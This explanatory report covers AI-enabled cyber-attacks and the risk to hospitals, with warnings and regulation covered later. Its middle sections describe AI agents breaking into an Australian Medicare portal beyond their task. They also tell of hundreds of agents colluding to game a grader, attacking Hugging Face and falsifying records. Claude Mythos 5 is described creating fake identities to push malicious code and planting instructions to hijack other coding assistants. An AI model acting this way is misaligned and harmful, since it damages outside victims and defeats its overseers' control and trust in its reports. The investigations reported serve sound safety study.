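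So far, AI has mainly made existing attackers faster, with a few ambiguous signs of new ones. This offers hospitals limited reassurance, because a criminal who used to attack three organisations a month and can now attack 17 adds as many victims as nearly five new criminals working at the old pace. If the headline of TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* is right, some hackers are launching so many AI-based attacks that they have no time to collect the ransoms. That doesn't help a hospital, whose systems stay locked whether or not anyone answers its messages.

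### How attackers kept their access to AI

All the hacking cases in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's widely available models. The company found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days while trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but did not gain access to the model.

Restricting the strongest models therefore seems to have worked, at least against the people Anthropic caught. Banning users of the ordinary models is harder. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model on a customer's account. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to their victims' keys once they found them. The activity then appeared under the name of a legitimate customer, who was billed for it, as a hospital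 could be if its key were used to attack another hospital.

### Whether any patient came to harm

Nobody has publicly linked patient harm to an attack in which criminals or spies used AI. The August 2025 extortion campaign came closest, because its victims included health-care providers and emergency services, but the criminal left their systems working.

Stolen records can still hurt people if they are used for blackmail, which contributed to a suicide in the Vastaamo case. For at least one victim of the 2025 extortionist, Claude Code drew up a plan that included blackmailing the individuals whose data had been stolen. Anthropic did not report that the extortionist contacted any individuals.

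Pogorelec reports that a quarter of respondents in the Semperis survey said employees or their relatives had needed medical or psychological treatment because of ransomware threats. The figure covers every kind of organisation and does not separate attacks that used AI from other attacks.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no patient has been harmed. King's College Hospital took a year to confirm one death, even with its own staff looking for it. Journalists are unlikely to ask about late test results at a health-care provider that Anthropic has not named. When ransomware stops care at a hospital, the only proof that the attacker used AI may be on the attacker's computer or in an AI company's logs, where hospital investigators would not normally look.

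## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website, though nobody had told it to attack anything. Criminals and spies chose the victims in the campaigns described in the previous section, but an agent can also break into a real system to finish some other task. Keeping the strongest models away from criminals does not reduce this danger. In the best-documented cases, the people running the agents worked for AI developers or for a government testing institute.

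### The Australian Medicare portal

The website belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's universal public health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Before dawn on 19 June, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

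OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

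Nobody has reported any effect on patients' care, and one would be surprising, since doctors don't need spending statistics to treat people. But an intruder who can run commands on a server can often do far more than read its files, and the published accounts don't cover what else this server could connect to.

*OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also breached Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

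### Why the government learned of it so late

The prime minister's office heard about the Medicare break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI itself apparently did not know about it for about the first 54 days. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that the company began after the Hugging Face attack described below.

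OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It said it had wanted to give the government a full account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The matter was with the government for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a generic inbox.

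OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives agents saved copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Australian activity. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had mistakenly made some of the tasks impossible.

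Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what happened next. Two came from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

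The agents were apparently trying to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task. However, they wrongly expected the marking program to check how they had got the answer, so they wanted to know how the marking worked. They hoped to find out from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face log-in details exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to make the company's server release unrelated data, and hundreds of other agents switched to the attack. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and spreading through its systems. The attack faded the following day, as many runs ended and the agents found little that helped them cheat.

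Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group and tended to help other agents.

No more than about 6% of the agents ever used the message board, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew joined in. Contact with other agents probably mattered a great deal, although many of the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this effect.

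The researchers did not examine how far the agents got into Hugging Face or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, agents had falsified some entries. The falsifications they saw were small, but a victim would need accurate records to find out what an agent had done to its systems.

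### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

What OpenAI knew before July may therefore matter. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), OpenAI says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If staff knew about the boards at the time, it is harder to call the attack unforeseeable, but the date alone does not show when they found out.

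### Claude Mythos 5 and the software project

In late July, UK AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks when its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

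In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. It also sent files to real people and planted instructions meant to hijack other AI coding assistants.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected that it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful. Hospitals use software built partly from public projects, so if one of those projects accepted malicious code from an agent, the code could reach a hospital even if the agent was not targeting hospitals.

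AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible without breaking the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

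### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 might have taken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Its reasoning, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, concluded that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably real, but the model still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run from just before the attack, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier steps to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer.

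After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even after 16 edits, it went on to attack in every sample.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the explicit order clearly worked much better than the evidence of harm. An order in the main instructions, where an operator would normally put it, might work better still, but nobody can list in advance every system an agent should leave alone.

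Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Mythos 5 stood out for its bad reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also use such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so this pattern supports the researchers' suspicion that the model was reasoning towards a conclusion that let it continue.

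### Anthropic's response

Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The company published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside AISI's.

The two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two possible reasons are better training and a greater tendency to recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think recognising the test may explain part of Opus 5.5's good result. If so, Opus 5.5 might behave worse on a hospital's network that did not resemble a test.

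Anthropic had already found other break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

### Real targets in unusual settings

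These incidents help fill two gaps in the simulated tests described earlier. The Last Ones starts an agent inside the network, whereas the agent in Australia found its own way in from the internet. AISI's ranges also have no human defenders, but Hugging Face did, and the agents still got partway into its systems.

The incidents are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen or succeed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate nearly 10,000 times higher. Many of Anthropic's transcripts may have involved no working connection, and AISI's task was unusually hard, so neither rate is much use for estimating a hospital's risk.

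The settings were also far from ordinary use. Most of the agents were attempting hacking tasks, and an agent told to break into a simulated network is more likely to break into a real one than an agent given an everyday office task. In August, AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

The Medicare case is harder to dismiss because the agent's task was ordinary research. But the agent ran inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards, so the case doesn't show that a released model would do the same. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the Australian break-in, but many useful agents need the internet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

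### What would have to differ for patients to be harmed

An agent would first have to reach a system that patient care depends on. For example, an agent researching hospital waiting times might try a hospital's own website after failing to find the figures elsewhere. If the hospital's systems were poorly separated, breaking into the website could give the agent a route to the laboratory systems or patient records.

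It would then have to stop or change something, not just copy files. None of these agents was trying to extort money, so they had no reason to lock a victim's systems as a ransomware criminal would, and an accident is more likely. During the ExploitGym runs, some agents tried to crash the programs they were working on to see if an easier version would load. If an agent tried the same thing on a laboratory's server, doctors could stop receiving results.

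The hospital's own response could also interrupt care, as it did in New Mexico. A hospital that discovered an AI agent in its network would have to decide whether to unplug its computers without knowing that the agent was only looking for statistics. It might divert ambulances because of a break-in that had damaged nothing. Of these possibilities, this one is closest to what happened in Australia.

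The developer could end the run and tell the hospital what the agent had done, which criminals rarely do. But ending the run would not restart a crashed server, and the developer would first have to notice the break-in. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the one in Australia, and its email then sat unread for a day and a half. A hospital would have had to decide whether to shut down its systems long before that email arrived.

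## The warnings of 2026, their critics and the proposed defences

In the summer of 2026, governments and AI companies warned that hospitals and other critical services had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Experts have predicted disastrous cyber-attacks since at least 2010, but the disasters have not happened. The usual explanation for this is least convincing for hospitals, and AI weakens part of it elsewhere too.

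### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber-security agencies of the "Five Eyes", an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, said in a joint statement that they expected frontier models to exceed what industry was planning for. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They said AI was already making attacks easier and leaving less time to fix a flaw before somebody used it, so assumptions about risk could go out of date within months.

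They urged organisations to connect fewer systems to the outside world, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten control of log-ins and rehearse for a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

The agencies gave no figures, cases or test results. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that they did not specifically cite secret intelligence either, though they may well have had some. A public briefing by one of the signatories, New Zealand's NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, relies on Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the agreement between governments and AI companies may therefore come from Anthropic's tests, although Britain had AISI's results as evidence.

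The agencies also left unclear what they expected to happen within months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* took them to mean that attackers could soon use powerful models, but criminals had been doing that since 2025. CyberScoop took them to mean that abilities like those of the best closed models would become widely available within the year. If the agencies meant that, they were roughly right, at least for simulated networks. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges.

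One of the signatories, Richard Horne of Britain's NCSC, had sounded calmer in April. Manthorpe reported in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026) that Horne did not then consider AI a national security threat, because new models were exposing more weaknesses rather than finding new kinds of attack. But he also wanted organisations to act with "10 times urgency", so his tone changed less than it appears. A hospital with an unsupported scanner is in more danger if attackers find the scanner's old flaws faster, even without new kinds of attack.

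### The letter from the AI companies

On 27 August, OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They predicted that attacks using AI would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims. They also argued that defenders had limited time to use AI to repair weaknesses that had built up over years.

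The signatories asked every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses almost as an emergency. They wanted security companies to help operators of critical services install AI tools and check that the fixes worked. They asked governments to pay for defence at services that cannot afford it, and to give hospitals access to capable models, authorised testing and practical help. They asked AI companies to provide access, training and "significant funding".

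Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments from its signatories.

Many of the signatories would profit if others took their advice. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the security company CrowdStrike as signatories. It also lists Visa and Mastercard, which have more to lose from attacks than to gain from selling defences. Sophos, which sells security products, signed too, and Peterson explained why in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

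The letter's timing was also convenient for OpenAI. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that the company had published its full technical report on the Hugging Face attack the day before. OpenAI's own agents carried out that attack. The signatories wanted AI companies to make agents traceable and accountable, but they did not ask any company to hold back a stronger model.

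The warning could still be right. AISI, which sells nothing, has measured the rapid improvement the signatories described. Axios also mentions an attack on US water systems that used a script apparently written by AI. But the prediction was about attacks in the coming months, and in November officials still had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in newly fixed flaws. The letter gave no figures to check the prediction against.

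### Why earlier predictions of catastrophe failed

In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (June 2025), Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and former head of the NCSC, tried to explain why the "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that a US defence secretary once warned of had not yet happened. He accepts that cyber-attacks do great damage. North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya together caused more than $10 billion of economic harm in six weeks of 2017. But he argues that three conditions have kept the damage short of catastrophe, and calls their combined effect the "digital security equilibrium".

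People rarely leave safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines cancelled many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely. If railway signals fail, the trains should stop.

Another is that the most damaging attacks have needed skilled people, years of preparation and some luck. Only a few states have managed them, and those states think carefully about the consequences. Martin cites the American assessment that China could do devastating damage to US infrastructure but is unlikely to try outside a serious escalation between the two countries.

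Finally, defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For example, both scan the internet for unpatched systems. Neither side has ever gained a comprehensive advantage.

Martin calls health care "the glaring exception" to the rule about safety, because losing a network can disrupt life-saving operations. The difference from transport seems to be that a train is safe once it stops, while a bleeding patient is still in danger if the hospital's work stops. Air traffic controllers also had to manage without their system only until the planes landed, whereas a hospital may have to work on paper for a month.

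Martin's evidence that few people have died is weaker than it seems. He notes that official statistics in most developed countries tend to attribute no deaths to cyber-attacks. As the section on measuring deaths explained, these counts could stay at zero even if attacks killed dozens of patients. Such deaths, for example one extra a month spread across American hospitals, would still be compatible with his main argument, which is about catastrophes like Pearl Harbor.

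He thinks AI does change the equilibrium. He says it improves some malicious tools and makes attacks cheaper and easier, though it does not create "magical new weapons". He worries most that the number of capable attackers, now small, could grow, because terrorist groups that have long wanted such tools might finally get them. He believes people can still choose not to hand safety over to computers, and that defenders can still keep up if they work at it.

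Martin therefore objects more to exaggeration than to the 2026 warnings. When AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview the following spring, he welcomed it for bringing more realism to the debate, according to The Record.

### Criminals who want money and not deaths

Most ransomware criminals do not want to kill anyone. A death brings more police attention and earns them no money. Qilin's representative expressed regret after the attack on Synnovis, and BYOD apologised and offered free decryption keys in New Mexico. This is a good reason to expect few deliberate killings for profit.

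Attackers' lack of intent to kill is a poor reason to expect few deaths. Neprash and colleagues attributed an estimated 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients to 74 attacks, about one per attack. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the average could be from about 0.3 to 1.6. As far as anyone knows, none of those attackers was trying to kill. If there were twice as many such attacks and hospitals coped no better, deaths would roughly double even if the attackers' motives stayed the same.

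A financial motive can make the harm worse. A criminal who locks a hospital's systems relies on the disruption to force somebody to pay, and that disruption endangers patients. Even if the criminal later apologises, clinics have already had to close.

Britain plans to ban public bodies and some operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, which might in time make hospitals less attractive targets. But criminals who gain access to systems in bulk may not notice whose systems they are locking. Synnovis never paid a ransom, and its refusal did not help the patients whose blood tests were delayed.

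Not every attacker is after money. Nobody has claimed responsibility for heating the freezers in French supermarkets, and the blood service is not known to have received a ransom demand. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September report had political aims. An attacker who wants attention might prefer to target a hospital because people could die there.

### Deterrence, and the people it doesn't reach

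Fear of retaliation probably deters capable states from deliberately attacking hospitals, since governments can identify and punish another state. It is less effective at preventing careless attacks. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts in England, and Martin himself calls the North Korean and Russian operations of 2017 "reckless". Neither operation required a decision to attack British patients in particular.

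Deterrence is weaker still for people with no territory, economy or reputation to protect. Until now, the difficulty of a major attack has stopped most of them. Somebody who spends ten years learning to break into networks usually also gains reasons for restraint, such as colleagues, an income and a fairly good idea of what might happen if they hit a hospital. A beginner with a capable AI agent may have none of these reasons.

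The campaigns described earlier do not show whether many such beginners exist. But new attackers and faster existing ones would both mean more attacks that could kill patients without anyone intending it, so the danger to hospitals does not depend on terrorists learning to hack.

The argument about deterrence does not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, because nobody had decided to attack those systems.

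### Are AI attacks easy to spot?

In March the NCSC described attacks run by AI as noisy and fairly easy to detect. In Irregular's tests, scores for evading detection barely improved between two generations of OpenAI's models. A hospital that monitors its network at all hours might therefore catch an agent and disconnect it before anything important fails.

The advantage may not last. The Record describes leaked Chinese documents about efforts to build AI systems that can move through a defended network without being detected. A ransomware attacker also needs to stay hidden only until the files are locked, when the victim will find out anyway.

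More attacks would also make it harder for hospitals to rely on detection. Suppose a hospital stops 95 of every 100 attempts to take over its network. If the number of attempts rises from 100 to 400, it has to stop 98.75% of them to keep the number that succeed at five, while its security team deals with four times as many alarms. AI tools could help the team sort through the alarms, but only if the hospital can obtain and use those tools.

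### Defences that make a break-in harder

The signatories of the August letter wanted to give hospitals defensive AI to find weaknesses or intruders before patients were affected. This approach has worked elsewhere. Software makers have used AI to fix thousands of flaws, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's agents. Neither example involved a hospital with old equipment and a small IT department.

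A longer list of flaws may not help such a hospital much. The signatories seem to have understood this, since they asked for practical support as well as software. For systems that cannot be fixed without disrupting an essential service, they recommended other protections, such as limiting what can connect to them. Testing is also risky, because an AI agent that probes a live laboratory server may crash it, so a hospital would want to start with a copy of the server or test at a quiet hour.

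*A second check at login* stops an intruder who has only a password, and many attacks start that way. AI agents that reached real systems this summer mostly used similarly basic methods. Beverley Bryant thought two-factor authentication might have prevented the Synnovis attack. The head of Change Healthcare's parent company told Congress that the criminals who disabled the large American payments company in February 2024 got in through a remote-access service that lacked two-factor authentication.

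Those attackers might have found another way in, so we can't tell from the two cases how many attacks a second check would prevent. A second check also does little against someone who steals a login token, which a computer receives after the user passes the check. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters collected such tokens for dozens of organisations. But a second check costs less than most of the alternatives, and there is little excuse for leaving any remote login without one.

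*Separating networks* limits how far an intruder can spread. It seems to have worked in London, where the attackers apparently never got from Synnovis into the hospitals' own systems. But the damage came from the loss of blood tests, which separation could not replace.

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's hardest range is a reason not to expect too much of network separation alone. The 3AM attacker even created links between schools' separate networks. Separation may delay an attack on a hospital by hours, which is valuable if someone is on duty to respond.

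### Defences that keep care going

Other defences are meant to stop a computer failure from delaying diagnoses once an attack has succeeded. They work just as well whether a novice, a state or a faulty update caused the failure, which is a big advantage when the risk from AI is disputed.

Of the proposed defences, paper procedures have the best record. Hillel Yaffe, the Israeli hospital that lost its computers in 2021, kept delivering babies and performing heart catheterisations while postponing whatever could wait. Paper is much less effective in laboratories, where the volume of work depends on networked machines. Synnovis fell to about 10% of its normal capacity when it switched to paper, so laboratories need to plan whose tests come first.

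Hospitals also have to practise. The Five Eyes agencies wanted boards to be confident that their protections would perform in a real incident, and hospitals can only find that out by testing them. If a ward works without its computers for one morning, staff will learn, for example, whether any of them knows the laboratory's phone number. The exercise inconveniences some patients, which is probably one reason hospitals don't do it more often.

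Backups shorten an outage if at least one copy is offline, where ransomware cannot delete it, and staff have tried restoring from it. Even then, Synnovis had to rebuild more than 60 connected systems. The order of repair matters a great deal, and Hillel Yaffe was surely right to restore its laboratory weeks before its email.

*Spare laboratory capacity* addresses the failure in London most directly. Urgent samples from GPs went to other laboratories that had room for them, and the French blood service saved its plasma by moving it to other cold stores with space.

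Spare capacity costs money. If a region had five equal laboratories and one failed, each of the other four would have to take on a quarter of its work, so none could normally run above 80% of capacity. Covering only the failed laboratory's urgent tests would be much cheaper. If a fifth of tests were urgent and the rest could wait, each laboratory could normally run at about 95%.

Software may be the harder part. A laboratory that has never worked with a hospital cannot send results directly to that hospital's patient records, so staff have to type them in or phone them through. Setting up the software links in advance might do more good than buying another analyser. South London and Maudsley's experience suggests that a lost link can take a long time to restore.

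### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 already require NHS trusts to protect the computer systems their services depend on. The government has no equivalent power over suppliers such as Synnovis, and ministers cite the attack on the company as a reason to change that.

The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* sets out when regulators could designate a company as a "critical supplier" under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The company must supply a regulated organisation directly and depend on computer systems to do so. A failure of those systems must be able to disrupt the service, and the disruption must be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life in some part of the country. The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically buy the service elsewhere.

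Synnovis seems to meet all of these. However, the government intends to exempt public bodies and organisations under their direct oversight, and two of the company's three owners are NHS trusts. Ministers presumably don't mean to exempt Synnovis, their main example, but the wording of the exemption will matter for other joint ventures.

The Bill leaves a designated supplier's duties to later regulations. The government's examples include stronger defences, an incident response plan, closer attention to the company's own suppliers and early reporting of serious attacks. Regulators could inspect companies and fine those that did not comply. None of the examples includes spare capacity, although a supplier is considered critical partly because there are few alternatives to it.

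The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* describes a requirement for organisations in general to submit a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. They would also have to report some break-ins that had not yet disrupted anything, such as when criminals are inside a hospital's network waiting to lock it. That could give other hospitals time to look for the same intruder. Such reporting would have helped little in London, where hospitals knew about the failure at once.

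In a committee debate in February, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026), MPs questioned how far the power would extend. The Conservative Ben Spencer pointed out that a hospital also stops working without cleaners, porters or taxis, and that nearly all the companies providing them use computers. Christopher Vince, a Labour MP, suggested looking at how quickly the loss of a service would matter. That is a sensible test for hospitals, because a late blood result can be dangerous within hours.

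Another Conservative, Alison Griffiths, raised the problem that many industries use the same few makes of control equipment, so one flaw could affect many services at once. The equipment is often bought through distributors, so a manufacturer may not know where its products are. The French refrigeration attacks later illustrated the problem. The condition that a critical supplier must supply a regulated organisation directly could exclude manufacturers that sell through distributors.

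By late November the Bill was close to becoming law. Peers had defeated the government twice in October, calling for regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers, as Alexander Martin reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

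Ministers have also added late amendments to it. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes one set, which would let them restrict risky technology suppliers. Another, dated 19 October in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, should help the government learn how security incidents involving AI happen.

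If the Bill passes, the government must still consult, write the regulations and give companies time to adjust before Synnovis has any duty under it. These steps are reasonable, but they will probably delay supplier duties until after an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra arrives, if the estimate of March to June 2027 is right.

The evidence that such duties work is modest. The government's 2020 review found that the regulations were raising security standards, but unevenly across industries, and its 2022 review called them a vital framework that needed updating. The government's summary of the reviews doesn't estimate how many attacks were prevented, though better standards should mean fewer successful ones. The official Michael Brunton-Spall has since told a Lords committee that government and the wider public sector have "extremely low levels of resilience".

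### The delayed American rule

The HIPAA Security Rule, the main American rule on protecting electronic health records, already applies to many suppliers. It covers hospitals and laboratories as well as "business associates", the companies that handle patients' information for them. An American equivalent of Synnovis would almost certainly fall under it.

The health department proposed a major update to the HIPAA Security Rule at the end of 2024. According to *Regulatory Alert — HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* (2026), it would require multi-factor authentication, encryption, separated networks, an inventory of equipment, faster notice of breaches, and written plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours.

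The current rule has long included some of these measures, but an organisation can decline them if it documents why they are unsuitable and adopts a reasonable alternative. ComplianceHub.Wiki argues that regulators have in practice expected multi-factor authentication and encryption for years, so the update would mostly remove excuses for not using them.

The 72-hour target matters most to patients. Synnovis took more than two months to restore its core systems, and Monadnock Community Hospital had still not recovered after three weeks. Meeting the target would have spared their patients most of the disruption. But a written plan does not guarantee that a hospital will meet the target, and a hospital that reconnects its computers in a hurry may let the intruder back in.

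The update is a long way from taking effect. The proposal attracted nearly 5,000 comments, and the planned date for a final version slipped from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The department also moved it from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) describes the new date as an estimate rather than a deadline. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) considers a revised or consolidated version more likely than the rule as proposed.

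| | British Bill | Proposed American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status at the start of December 2026 | Before Parliament | Final version planned for July 2027 |
| Would it cover a company like Synnovis? | Only if a regulator designated the company | Almost certainly, as the current rule does |
| Security duties | For later regulations to define | Written into the proposal |
| Time to restore systems | Not specified | A plan for 72 hours |
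| Who would pay first? | The supplier, including possible regulator's charges | The supplier |

### Who would pay

A laboratory company that has to spend more on security will try to charge its customers more. In Britain, those customers are the NHS. Two of Synnovis's customers are also owners, so they could pay through higher prices or lower profits. Under the Bill, regulators could also recover the full cost of their oversight from the companies they regulate.

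The government puts the cost of the Bill at less than £150 million a year across all industries. The Synnovis attack cost the company £32.7 million and the local NHS £35.7 million, though these figures may overlap. Preventing two to four such attacks a year would therefore cover the Bill's cost, even without counting harm to patients. However, nobody yet knows what critical suppliers will have to do. Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, quoted a statement in the government's impact assessment that the cost of these suppliers' security measures and the number of small companies affected could not be estimated.

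The American health department estimated that its proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year. Hospitals and their suppliers would have to pay most of that. A large chain can spread the cost of new software and staff over dozens of hospitals, while a 25-bed hospital such as Monadnock needs much of the same equipment for far fewer patients.

The August letter's signatories wanted governments to fund defences for services that could not afford their own, and AI companies to contribute. Neither the British Bill nor the American rule would require AI companies to pay for hospitals' defences. For now, hospitals have to pay for spare laboratory links and weekend network monitoring from the same budget that pays for nurses.
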